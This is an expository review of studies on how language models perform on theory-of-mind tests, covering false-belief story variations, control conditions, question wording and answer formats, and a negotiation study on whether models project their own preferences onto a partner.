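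Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for GPT-4's errors. First, people rarely write down the obvious, so scenes in which someone looks for an object and finds it in plain view are less common in text than in life. Models may therefore favor surprising endings. Second, training to follow instructions may lead models to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that Sam can't read. Both explanations fit the errors, but the researchers did not test them separately.

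### How newer models handle the changes

The new altered stories in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* cover seven of Ullman's eight changes, with two questions about each. Each answer could earn one point, or half a point if the explanation came close.

| Model | Five other changes (out of 10) | Transparent containers in a transfer story (out of 2) | "On" instead of "in" (out of 2) |
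|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude without reasoning | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Models no longer made most of the errors seen in 2023, but almost all of them still failed on the two changes on which GPT-4 had scored zero. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. In its reasoning summary, Claude noted that Adu had not seen the move, called the story a "classic false belief task", and concluded that he would look on the chest. It did not mention that Adu might see the flower when he walked in.

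The researchers doubt that a familiar plot simply triggered a familiar answer here, though it looks that way. They argue that the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the room, whereas a language model has to work out from words that an object on a suitcase is in plain view. Earlier work supports part of this explanation. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story in small steps and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes its contents. According to Keller and Eisenmann, stating such inferences outright removed many of the errors.

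However, the newer reasoning models did well on the transparent bag. If their answers took into account that Sam can see the popcorn through the plastic, a general failure to handle transparency can't be the whole explanation. The difference may be that Ullman's bag story states that one can see what is inside, while his story about the cat leaves the reader to infer that John looks at the containers. The two explanations are compatible, since a model may be more likely to answer according to the usual plot when the fact that changes the answer is only implied. With only one new story for each change, the results can't separate the two explanations.

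The same paper reproduces scores that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi. The scores separate false-belief questions from true-belief ones and show how large a difference between the two an average can hide.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
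| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

As o3-mini reasoned for longer, its average score stayed the same, but its answers shifted almost entirely towards false belief. A test with only false-belief stories would have shown an improvement from 62.5% to 99.5%. With more effort, o1 improved on true-belief questions and stayed above 95% on false-belief ones, so the shift does not occur in every model. But o1-preview's perfect score on false-belief questions is poor evidence that it tracks beliefs, because it got nearly two thirds of the easier true-belief questions wrong.

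All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes frontier models' performance on theory-of-mind tests as brittle under simple changes. If a new model passes the stories with transparent containers, the result will be hard to interpret because Ullman's examples have been public since February 2023. He foresaw this problem and declined to publish a program for generating more alterations because developers could train on its output.

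### What "thinks" gives away

Trott and colleagues ran fixed copies of 41 open-weight models themselves, so training away is not a concern in their study. They designed their passages to separate what a character knows from several cues in the text. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is away or, in the true-belief version, while he is there. The passage ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David looks for the wine in the".

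There were 12 such stories, each in 16 versions. The versions varied whether David was present, whether the wording was "thinks" or "looks", which place the passage mentioned first, and which it mentioned last. Every version named both places twice. A model that always preferred the first place mentioned, the last one, or the one where people usually keep wine would therefore be right half the time.

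Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the two places can reveal sensitivity to David's knowledge even when the model gives wrong answers. Suppose a model assigns "garage" four times the probability of "fridge" when David is away, but only twice the probability when he is present. David's presence shifts the probabilities in the right direction, but the model still chooses the garage both times and scores 50%. Of the 41 models, 14 showed reliable sensitivity, always in the right direction. All seven larger models in a supplementary test did too, though their accuracy was only 57.8% to 73.4%.

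The models also tended to favour the object's starting location more after "thinks" than after "looks for", and this tendency was stronger in larger models. Trott and colleagues suggest that this comes from how people use the word "thinks". Someone who says "John thinks the book is in the box" often implies that it isn't, since otherwise they might have said "knows". This hint makes a correct answer more likely when the character's belief is false, but less likely when it is true. A questionnaire that contains only false-belief stories and asks what characters "think" therefore overestimates the respondent's ability to track beliefs.

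When the researchers returned to their data from adults, they found the same bias, with a size near the middle of the range for the models. They estimated that the word "thinks" nearly tripled the odds that a person would name the starting place. Studies of false belief use both "Where does Maxi think the chocolate is?" and "Where will Maxi look?", but the two questions may therefore not be interchangeable. The adults read text, however, and children watching dolls may respond differently.

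The models reproduced much less of the effect of David's presence. His presence influenced people more than any of the 41 models, and it still predicted people's answers after the researchers controlled for a model's preferences. The best model's preferences explained 26% of the variation in human answers from one passage to another. That figure probably understates the similarity, because each of the 613 people completed only one of the 192 passages, which gives about three answers per passage. With so few answers, much of the variation is due to chance, which no model could predict.

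*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains that if word statistics fully accounted for people's answers, exposure to language could in principle be enough to produce theory of mind. Otherwise, people may also need other experience or an innate ability. The study favours the second possibility, but only for the word statistics these models learned. A much stronger model that got every passage right would account for the effect of David's presence almost automatically, but this would show little about how people get them right.

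A passing score is ambiguous in human tests too. Even small models that only predict text respond somewhat to who was in the room, so an adult who completes such a passage correctly might be relying partly on familiar patterns of language. Trott and colleagues recommend testing both people and models on a wider range of scenarios, to reduce the chance that either succeeds by exploiting one kind of story.

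### Which control excludes which shortcut

The strongest objection to Ullman's argument comes from human data. Ullman assumed that his changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, and people failed on half of the alterations. GPT models also did poorly, as in earlier studies. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, accept that the changes make the stories harder in ways unrelated to belief, but point out that the models did significantly worse than the people. A wrong answer about a transparent box therefore can't by itself show that the respondent lacks theory of mind. However, the human result doesn't make the models' passes on the standard story more convincing, since people may also be following a familiar script.

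Defenders of the high scores can also point to GPT-4's success on the new items by Kosinski and by Strachan and colleagues. Keller and Eisenmann report that on a broader set of theory-of-mind questions, which Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch in 2024, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task but well above chance. The objection that a model may have memorized the plot still applies to the false-belief items.

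True-belief controls can detect more of these shortcuts, but which ones depends on what happens in the story. In the control used by Strachan and colleagues, the second character moves a different object while the first is away. A respondent who names the last place mentioned fails this control, but one who always names the place where the character left the object passes, because that answer is right in both the false-belief story and the control. The second respondent would fail the control in the study of 41 models, where the character watches the object being moved and should look in the new place.

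| Control | Shortcut it excludes | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New names, objects and wording | Recalling a published item | Following the usual plot |
| Swapping the two places or contents | Relying on associations, such as forks with kitchens | Following the usual plot |
| Someone moves a different object | Naming the last place mentioned | Always naming the original place |
| The character watches the move | Always naming the original place | Naming the original place whenever the character has been away |
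| The character has been away but can see or is told where the object is | Naming the original place whenever the character has been away | Always naming the real location, unless standard stories count too |
| A fixed copy of a model that predates the items | Training on the items, before or after a failure | Following the usual plot, relying on associations |

Kosinski blocks several of these shortcuts by swapping the contents, including true-belief controls and requiring the model to get everything right. A model could still pass with a more complicated rule, such as naming the original place if the character was away, nobody told her about the move, and she can't see the object. Each added condition brings such a rule closer to tracking what the character knows.

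Hu and colleagues distinguish between giving the answers people give and reaching them by the same kind of computation. Whether a model's right answers count as theory of mind depends on which of these the term requires. They compare the problem to the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognizes itself by touching a red dot on its forehead. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot would pass without recognizing itself, though the test could still be a good one for animals.

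## Wrong answers caused by the question and not by the ability

Wrong answers can mislead as much as right ones. A model may be able to work out what a character believes and still be marked wrong, because the question's wording led it to a different answer or because the researcher counted a cautious answer as an error.

### Difficulties that belong to the test

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain auxiliary task demands with an example from arithmetic. Larger numbers make a sum harder, but that difficulty is part of arithmetic. Turning the sum into a word problem adds a reading demand that is not part of arithmetic. Removing the reading demand makes the test a better measure of arithmetic, though not necessarily a more lenient one.

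The idea comes from research on children. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects an adult names, long before they can say the words, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and colleagues cite five studies of theory of mind, published between 1990 and 2023, in which simpler tasks revealed some ability in young children who would otherwise have failed. Wellman and colleagues found, however, that performance rises with age even on easier versions.

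Hu and Frank looked for the same pattern in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and tested each task in two ways. For some tasks, they had the model write an answer, and separately compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of answers. For others, they asked the model about language, such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, and separately compared the probabilities it gave to the sentences themselves. Comparing probabilities, the less demanding method, generally gave higher scores, and the gap was larger in smaller models. The effect of model size on the gap was statistically significant in three of the four kinds of task.

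None of these tasks involved beliefs, so the size of the effect in theory-of-mind interviews is unknown. If the effect also occurs there, the question format lowers a small model's score more than a large model's, and giving both the same questionnaire exaggerates the difference in what they understand.

### Did Lisa know that the curtains were new?

The best worked example is Strachan and colleagues' follow-up to their faux pas test, on which GPT-4 had scored below adults and LLaMA2-70B above them. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The researchers asked four questions about each story but scored only the last, which in this case was whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer to the scored question was always "no".

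GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 recognized that the remark would hurt Jill, but when asked what Lisa knew, they usually answered that the story did not make it clear. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for the wrong answers. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. They might generate the right interpretation but be unable to rank it above the others. Or they might be able to identify the most likely interpretation but not commit to it, which the researchers call hyperconservatism.

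Instead of asking "Did Richard remember James had given him the toy aeroplane for his birthday?", the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Richard remembered or did not remember. Under the new wording, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. GPT-3.5, which had failed almost every story under the original wording, missed the faux pas in only about 9% of cases and needed a follow-up prompt in about 3%.

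This result supports hyperconservatism, but the new question also offered the right answer as one of two options. Since the right answer never changed, a model that always chose "did not remember" would have scored perfectly. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each with three endings. In one story, Michael, who was awkward at school and wrote poetry, has become confident and meets his old classmate Amanda at a reunion. In the faux pas version, she tells him she hopes an awkward boy who wrote poetry won't be there. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks Michael whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she knows who he is.

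Each model answered every version 15 times in separate chats, for a total of 270 answers per model, and 900 people answered one item each. Both GPT-4 and the people chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral version, and "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge. GPT-4 gave an unsure answer 42 times out of 90 for the neutral stories, compared with six for the faux pas and 17 for implied knowledge. People did so in only 28 of 303 answers to the neutral stories. GPT-4 was therefore more cautious than people, but less so when the story gave more evidence.

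LLaMA2-70B never gave an unsure answer. It chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral version, but its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral version and the one that implied knowledge. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. Its high score on the original test was therefore probably due largely to a tendency to attribute ignorance. However, its answers did depend partly on the story, and the data are too weak to rule out an effect of implied knowledge.

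Whether GPT-4's original answers were wrong is debatable. In the reviews published by Nature Human Behaviour, one referee agreed with GPT-4's answer that another story, about an apple pie, left the speaker's knowledge unclear. Only 78% of people gave the expected answer to that story, compared with 92% for the story about the curtains.

Another referee asked GPT-4 two such questions without giving it a story. GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes", both when asked whether someone had said something they should not have and when asked whether a character was more likely to have known a certain fact. The second tendency can't explain GPT-4's success on the reworded test, because the right answer there was that the speaker did not know. But it does show that a question can produce a consistent answer even when the model has no evidence for it.

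Strachan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 avoided committing to an answer because OpenAI had trained it not to make things up. They did not test this explanation. The GPT results date from 2023, so newer models may be less cautious. Even so, a researcher who counts "I can't tell" as a failure can't distinguish caution from a lack of understanding.

### What a written story implies

In a written story, somebody chose to include every detail, and readers look for the reason. A child watching the scene acted out with dolls doesn't need to be told that Sally can't smell the marble. Hu and colleagues give an example in which the story adds that Sam can neither smell nor taste what is in a bag. Because this would be obvious to anyone watching, a reader may conclude from its mention that Sam has to rely on the label, even if the bag is transparent.

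A single word can have the same effect. In one of the altered stories by Shapira and colleagues, a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label "clearly states" that it holds video files. A new engineer finds the drive, her boss tells her to ignore the label because the drive contains audio, and she reads the label. She should believe her boss, but "confusingly" suggests that somebody in the story is about to be confused. A more neutral version might read:

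> A hard drive on a shelf contains audio files. Its label says "video files". A new engineer finds the drive. Her boss tells her that it contains audio files and that the label is wrong. She reads the label.

Even in this version, ending with the label may suggest that the label matters. A researcher could move the sentence about the label before the boss's remark in half the trials.

Kosinski's standard story about the popcorn also introduces the misleading label with "yet". There the word hints at the correct answer, because Sam does have a false belief. The same word can therefore raise scores on the standard stories and lower them on the altered ones, exaggerating the drop that researchers take as evidence of a shortcut. Hu and colleagues offer these items as illustrations and don't measure how much the wording matters.

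Trott and colleagues found that the verb "thinks" pushes both models and people towards the false-belief answer. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a strong effect of this kind in two families of open models, Olmo 2 and Pythia. A similar effect appeared when the question was about the character who had moved the object and so knew where it was. This effect was particularly strong when the *other* character should have had a false belief, as if the model had mixed up the two characters. The verb may partly explain why GPT-3.5 wrongly said that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although Mark had moved it to the box himself.

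### The same questions with and without options

Answer formats can matter far more than single words. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models, without extended reasoning, on 900 questions about nested beliefs. The models answered each question first in open form and then with seven options: the right answer, five other possibilities from the story, and "I don't know". The last column below gives the calculated score each model would get if it guessed at random among the options whenever its open answer was wrong.

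| Model | Open answer | Seven options | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0% | 92.4% | 43.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 44.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 30.0% | 45.3% |

Claude had the lowest score on open questions and by far the highest when given answer options. Guessing alone could explain Gemini's improvement but not Claude's. Claude may have had many of the answers but failed to produce them without options, or it may have used the options to rule out wrong answers. You et al. treat the open score as their main measure because options can supply cues, but they don't establish which explanation applies to Claude. DeepSeek did worse with options, perhaps because some wrong options were misleading, such as the object's real location.

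Two smaller open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, also favoured option A. This did not inflate their scores, because You and colleagues had spread the right answers evenly over the seven positions. In a questionnaire that often put the right answer first, the same bias would raise the models' scores and look like understanding.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* found that multiple-choice options can lower reasoning models' scores. On HiToM, a set of stories with nested beliefs, DeepSeek-R1 and the small model Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode scored much higher when the options were removed. The researchers concluded from the reasoning traces that these models were matching the story to the listed answers instead of working out the belief.

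Some of the errors may simply be responses that were cut off. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens, or fragments of text, wherever they could adjust the setting. R1's errors were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about the length at which such a limit would cut off an English text. If the limit applied to R1, some of its wrong answers may have been unfinished, and a list of options to compare would have made that more likely. This explanation would also fit the rise in Qwen3-8B's score from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

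### Wording an interview with an agent

Questions to an agent can go wrong in the same ways. The examples below use the bomb-defusing game, a bluffing game and Decrypto.

| Question | Problem | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Bravo lie about the bomb? | It takes for granted that Bravo lied, when Bravo may have been mistaken | What did Bravo believe about the bomb when it sent that message? |
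| Does Charlie know about the bomb in Room 5? | It tells an agent that has never been there that the room contains a bomb | What, if anything, does Charlie believe about Room 5? |
| Did your opponent know you were bluffing? | A cautious agent may answer that it can't be sure | How likely is it that your opponent thought you were bluffing? |
| Did Eve think the first keyword was "river" or "candle"? | It supplies two guesses that the agent might not have considered | What did Eve think the first keyword was? |

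Replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones has drawbacks too. Open answers are harder to score, and an agent may answer vaguely even when it could have picked the right option. Researchers can copy the agent and ask one copy the open question and other copies the multiple-choice question, with the options in a different order each time. If the two formats give very different results, as they did for Claude, neither score alone is a reliable measure of what the agent understood.

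Researchers can easily test for leading questions in the same way, by asking one copy of the agent "Why did Bravo lie?" and another "Why was Bravo mistaken?" If both copies accept the premise of their question, the agent is following the wording rather than the evidence. The referee's check of leaving out the story also works for interviews. If an agent gives the same answer with an empty transcript, the researcher can learn only about the question from that answer, not about the game.

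Long transcripts are harder to control for. Hu and colleagues list longer texts and more characters among the demands that can hide an ability, but don't measure either effect. A researcher could ask a factual question about the same turn, such as who was in the room, to check that the agent can find the relevant passage. Shortening the transcript to a few turns would reduce the demand, but it would also show the agent where to look, much as an unnecessary detail in a story hints at what matters.

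### Harder items exclude shortcuts but add demands

Researchers who want to rule out shortcuts usually make their items more complicated, and people then start to fail them too. In their reply to the referees, Strachan and colleagues report that people did poorly on Ullman's altered stories when the character could learn the truth only after coming back into the room, and better when the character already knew it. The harder stories were those with transparent containers and those with the object in plain view, the two kinds that even the newer reasoning models mostly failed.

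You et al. faced the same problem with nested beliefs. To answer where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, a respondent only needs to remember the cake's last move if all four characters watched it together. They therefore wrote questions in which each added layer depends on a different event. At the fourth order, 20 adults answered 6.7% of these correctly, compared with 41.7% of control questions that allowed simpler solutions. The adults could not reread the stories, so memory must account for some of their errors, and nobody would conclude from these scores that they lacked a theory of mind.

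The four models had the text available and averaged 20.0% on fourth-order questions without extended reasoning, but 60.5% with it. Their average rose to 83.2% when they only had to record who had seen what, and who knew about it, while an ordinary program worked out the answer from these records. The program may have removed an auxiliary demand, or it may have done part of the theory of mind for them, since combining several people's perspectives is what a nested question is supposed to test. The scores can't settle this, because it depends on what one counts as part of the ability.

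Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list the demands of each test, add control conditions to check whether the model can meet them, and measure human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. For a story with a transparent box, a control question could be whether someone who looks at the box can see the cat inside. A model that gets this wrong has trouble with transparency, so its answer about the character's belief is weak evidence about its theory of mind.

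How much difficulty to leave in also depends on the purpose of the test. Hu and colleagues accept that a company may want to know about every failure, whatever the cause, if it plans to use a model where a misunderstanding could cause emotional or physical harm. A researcher who wants to know whether the model can attribute beliefs needs items that test as little else as possible.

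## Whether answers track the other party or only the transcript

Suppose an agent has just negotiated a job offer, and a researcher asks it what the employer cared about most. If the agent says "the start date", it may have inferred this from the employer's offers, picked the issue the employer mentioned most often, or named its own top priority. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tried to separate these possibilities. They fixed the right answer before the negotiation began, and afterwards changed one thing at a time in what the respondent read.

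### Two private point tables

Two agents negotiated either a job offer or a supplier contract, covering five issues, each with five possible outcomes. Each agent had a private table that divided 100 points unequally among the issues. A job candidate, for example, might have 40 points for salary and 5 for a parking space. Each agent was also supposed to refuse any deal worth less than 30% of its maximum score.

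Two of the issues mattered much more to one side than to the other, so the agents could trade concessions on them. A candidate who cares most about salary can give way on location to an employer who cares most about location. On a third issue, the two sides had equal and opposite interests. A fourth was compatible, meaning both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice that they agreed. The fifth hardly mattered to either side. There were 3,125 possible deals (5⁵), few enough for a computer to score them all.

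Models from two families played each of 40 scenarios four times, for a total of 160 negotiations. They swapped seats, and the instructions either required them to describe their priorities honestly or allowed them to mislead.

The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, after about six turns, but their deals wasted an average of 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together. Only 0.7% were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deal would have been better for one side without being worse for the other. On the compatible issue, where both sides wanted the same outcome, 76.6% of deals missed it. Deals picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have wasted 24.1% of the value and missed the compatible outcome 75.2% of the time. The agents therefore did slightly better than chance overall, but no better on the compatible issue. Giving them permission to mislead made little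 difference.

Li and colleagues see the missed issue as a sign of the incompatibility bias, people's tendency to assume that the other side's preferences are the opposite of their own. But the agents missed it about as often as they would have by picking deals at random, so they may not have considered it at all.

### One transcript, nine versions of the question

As in the Werewolf study, the researchers then froze the transcripts. They prepared nine versions of a question for each of the two seats in every negotiation, 2,880 questions in all, and had a single model answer them. That model saw the list of issues, one point table and the transcript. In eight of the versions, it had to report the other side's top priority, full ranking, point weights and limit, along with any issues it thought were compatible.

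| What changed | Top priority right | Rank correlation | Compatible issue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the reader is addressed as the negotiator | 51.2% | 0.491 | 36.9% |
| The reader is an outsider with a stake of its own | 53.8% | 0.501 | 35.0% |
| Outsider whose table matches the partner's | 66.6% | 0.554 | 34.1% |
| Outsider whose table reverses the partner's | 51.6% | 0.435 | 35.3% |
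| The partner's messages sound assertive | 52.5% | 0.502 | 36.2% |
| The partner's messages sound accommodating | 47.2% | 0.479 | 39.4% |
| The partner is described as senior | 52.8% | 0.491 | 34.1% |
| The partner is described as junior | 52.8% | 0.512 | 34.1% |

The rank correlation is Kendall's, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose the partner's true order is salary, location, bonus, start date, parking, and the reader reports location, salary, bonus, parking, start date. The reader puts eight of the ten pairs in the right order and reverses two, so the correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A perfect ranking scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. A second reader that reported salary, start date, location, bonus, parking would also reverse two pairs and score 0.6, even though only the second reader got the top priority right. The average of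 0.491 in the first row corresponds to about two and a half reversed pairs.

A reader that picked issues at random would name the other party's top priority 20% of the time. The two sides' top priorities always differed, so a reader that used this fact to rule out its own top priority would be right 25% of the time. The observed rate was 51.2%, well above both figures. However, the reader's stated confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers, averaging 0.54 when it named the top priority correctly and 0.52 when it did not.

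It is hard to say how much better a good reader could have done, because nobody asked people to read these transcripts, and some of the negotiators were allowed to mislead. *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation* (Chawla, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) offers the nearest human comparison, using conversations in which people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. One of the researchers, acting as an expert reader, identified a negotiator's exact order of priorities in 75% of 100 conversations, and a model trained for the task did so in 66%. Guessing the order of three issues would succeed about 17% of the time. Even in this much simpler negotiation, the expert missed a quarter of the orders, partly because people often say little about their second and third choices.

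Li and colleagues also conclude that having negotiated a deal gives no advantage over reading someone else's transcript, since the scores of 51.2% as negotiator and 53.8% as outsider are not reliably different. But the same model read the same text in both cases. Each negotiation had one agent from each model family, so the reader's family could have filled at most half the negotiating roles, and even in those cases the reader had only the transcript. The comparison shows that calling the reader a negotiator or an outsider in the prompt makes little difference. To find out whether taking part helps, a researcher would have to question the agents that negotiated, with their own notes or reasoning traces still in the context.

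### The reader's own table

The third and fourth rows of the table test for projection. The researchers used an outsider because a negotiator's past offers would no longer make sense if its point table changed. The outsider reads the same words and offers both times, and only its own point table changes. It named the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched the partner's and 51.6% when its table was the reverse, a difference of 15 points (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1). The difference was between 13.8 and 17.5 points for every combination of model family and seat.

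The outsider scored 53.8% with its ordinary table. Of the 15-point difference, 12.8 points are therefore a gain when the tables match, and only 2.2 points are a loss when they are reversed. At first sight, projection seems to help a lot when it happens to be right and do little harm otherwise.

That impression depends on the baseline. The outsider's ordinary table apparently belonged to one of the negotiators, whose top priority always differed from the partner's. Suppose the reader names its own top priority 15% of the time, whatever the transcript contains, and otherwise reads the transcript with 61% accuracy. With a matching table it would score 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.61, or about 67%. With any table that has a different top issue, including the ordinary one, it would score 0.85 × 0.61, or about 52%. These figures are close to the real ones. With no table it would score 61%, so a matching table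 would add six points and a differing one would subtract nine. The rank correlations are consistent with this explanation, rising by 0.053 from the baseline with a matching table and falling by 0.066 with a reversed one. The study did not include a version without a table, which would test the explanation directly.

Li and colleagues also report that the point weights the reader attributed to the partner shifted by 6.5 points between the matching and the reversed table, where a perfect reader would show no shift. This is weaker evidence than the gap in accuracy, because the shift is a distance and can't be negative. A model that gives slightly different numbers each time would show some shift even if it read the same prompt twice, whereas random variation is as likely to shrink the accuracy gap as to widen it.

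The partner's tone mattered less. A model rewrote the partner's messages in an assertive or an accommodating style without changing the offers, and the reader did 5.3 points better with the assertive version. Most of this gap came from the reader doing worse with the accommodating version, since it scored 51.2% on the original messages. The gap may not be a bias, because someone who says "I need the early start" gives better evidence of a priority than someone who says that an early start would be nice.

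The seniority label changed accuracy on the top priority by 0.0 points, though some of the reader's answers may still have changed if as many became wrong as became right. The reader's estimate of the partner's limit rose by 1.1 points when the partner was labeled senior. The average error rose by the same amount, which can happen only if nearly all the estimates were already too high. Since the true limit was 30 and the average error was about 23, the estimates must typically have been around 53. Every negotiator's own limit was also 30, so projection would have given exactly the right answer in this case.

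### Is it wrong to start from yourself?

Li and colleagues treat any influence of the reader's own table as a failure of inference. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether it is an error for people to judge others by themselves. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) showed that people see their own responses as relatively common. In one of its studies, which Dawes (1999) recounts in *A message from psychologists to economists*, the researchers asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent!" Those who agreed estimated that 62% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 29%.

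The two groups can't both be right, but Dawes denied that this makes them irrational. If one person draws a blue chip from a bag with an unknown mixture of red and blue chips, and another draws a red one, they should give different estimates of the proportion of blue chips because they have seen different evidence. If every proportion was equally likely beforehand, the first should estimate two thirds and the second one third. A person's own response to a question is likewise a sample of one from their population, and ignoring it would throw away information. In a study Dawes describes, Oregon students guessed how most Berkeley students had answered a personality questionnaire. They were fairly accurate when they guessed that the majority agreed with them, but had no accuracy when they guessed that it did not.

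The argument allows a person to count their own response as only one observation. If the two people each learn that twenty other draws were all blue, their estimates should become 96% and 91%, a gap of four points instead of 33. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, found that people don't adjust like this. Their subjects still favoured their own answers when they knew that twenty randomly chosen others had all given the same answer, and neither a warning about the bias nor feedback on each estimate removed it. Dawes accepted that giving one's own response more weight than another person's is an error.

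The reader in *Mind or Message?* had some reason to give weight to its own table. It didn't know how the researchers had made the tables, and a reader with a stake in "deals of this kind" might reasonably expect others with such a stake to want similar things. But it also had a whole negotiation to read, which should have counted for much more. The 15-point effect looks too large to come from a sensible starting assumption, though nobody can say what size would be right without knowing how much the transcripts reveal.

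A researcher could cut each frozen transcript after two turns, four turns and so on, and compare the matching and reversed tables at each point. If the reader uses its own preferences only until it has better evidence, the gap between the two should shrink as the transcript gets longer. *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness* (2017) found this pattern in people, who first guessed that someone else shared their attitudes to risk, effort and delay, then gradually corrected the guess as they saw what the other person chose. Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, likewise found that one's own preferences can be a useful starting point. However, *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) had 73 participants alternate between making their own choices and predicting another person's, and found no significant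 link between what they preferred and what they predicted.

Language models show false consensus outside negotiations too. *People will agree what I think* (2024) adapted the classic experiment for them and found the effect, which was smallest when the prompt supplied opposing information and asked for reasoning in several steps. Models can keep another party's preferences apart from their own when they are told the other party's preferences. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents in a car sale a ranked summary of the other side's priorities, and those agents described them accurately and early in their reasoning traces. The reader in *Mind or Message?* had to infer the priorities from offers and arguments, which left it more room to fill gaps from its own table.

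Projection can hurt a negotiator even when it is a reasonable first guess. In *False Consensus, Stereotypic Cues, and the Perception of Integrative Potential in Negotiation*, Bottom and Paese (1997) argue that projection leads people to expect a contest over a fixed sum. If I care most about salary and assume that you do too, I won't look for something to trade.

It can also distort a test. By the rough calculation above, the same reader would score 67% on a test in which both sides have the same top priority and 52% on one in which their top priorities differ, although it reads the transcripts equally well in both. A respondent that ignored the transcript and always reported its own top priority would score 100% on the first test and 0% on the second. Li and colleagues therefore recommend scoring aligned and opposed pairs separately.

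In ordinary negotiations, people with matching preferences may also give better evidence of what they want. Chawla and colleagues found that their trained model recovered the exact order of preferences in 69% of the more competitive conversations, where both people tended to want the same things, and in 60% of the others. People who compete for the same items say more about what they want. A high score on well-matched pairs can therefore come from projection, from more revealing conversations, or from both. Holding the transcript fixed and changing only the reader's preference table separates the two explanations.

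### What does my partner think I want?

In the ninth version of the question, the reader had to say what its partner believed the reader's top priority was. Li and colleagues scored the answers against what the partner had reported in the first version, much as the researchers behind the bomb-defusing game had suggested scoring Alpha against Charlie's belief state. The answers matched the partner's reports 72.5% of the time, although those reports were right only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents track the conversation far better than the mind behind it, and that they stay accurate about a partner's belief even when that belief is wrong.

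The averages don't support the last part very well. Of 320 answers, 232 matched the partner's report and 220 named the reader's true top priority. The report was right in 164 cases, and in those an answer that matched it also named the true priority. In the other 156, an answer could do one or the other but not both. These totals imply that between 148 and 164 answers did both.

| Partner's report about the reader | Cases | Reader's answer matched the report | Reader's answer named its true top priority |
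|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 164 | 148 to 164 | 148 to 164 |
| Wrong | 156 | 68 to 84 | 56 to 72 |
| All | 320 | 232 | 220 |

The reader predicted the partner's report at least 90% of the time when the partner was right, but only 44% to 54% of the time when the partner was wrong. The cases where the partner was wrong are the real test, just as the Sally-Anne task requires Sally to be wrong about where the marble is. When the partner is right, the reader can predict its report without tracking what it believes.

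A success rate of around one half is respectable with five issues to choose from. But in 36% to 46% of these cases the reader credited its partner with knowing the truth. This resembles the curse of knowledge, which GPT-5 did not show in the container task in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*. A mild tendency of this kind can be rational. Vanberg's *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* extends Dawes's argument to beliefs about beliefs. Suppose people's inclinations reflect a shared but unknown tendency, and each person's inclination matches it with probability 0.8. I should then expect a stranger to share my inclination with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. By the same reasoning, I should expect the stranger to assign a probability of 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.56 to my having my inclination. The effect is weak, and it should matter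 little once two parties have spent six turns telling each other what they want.

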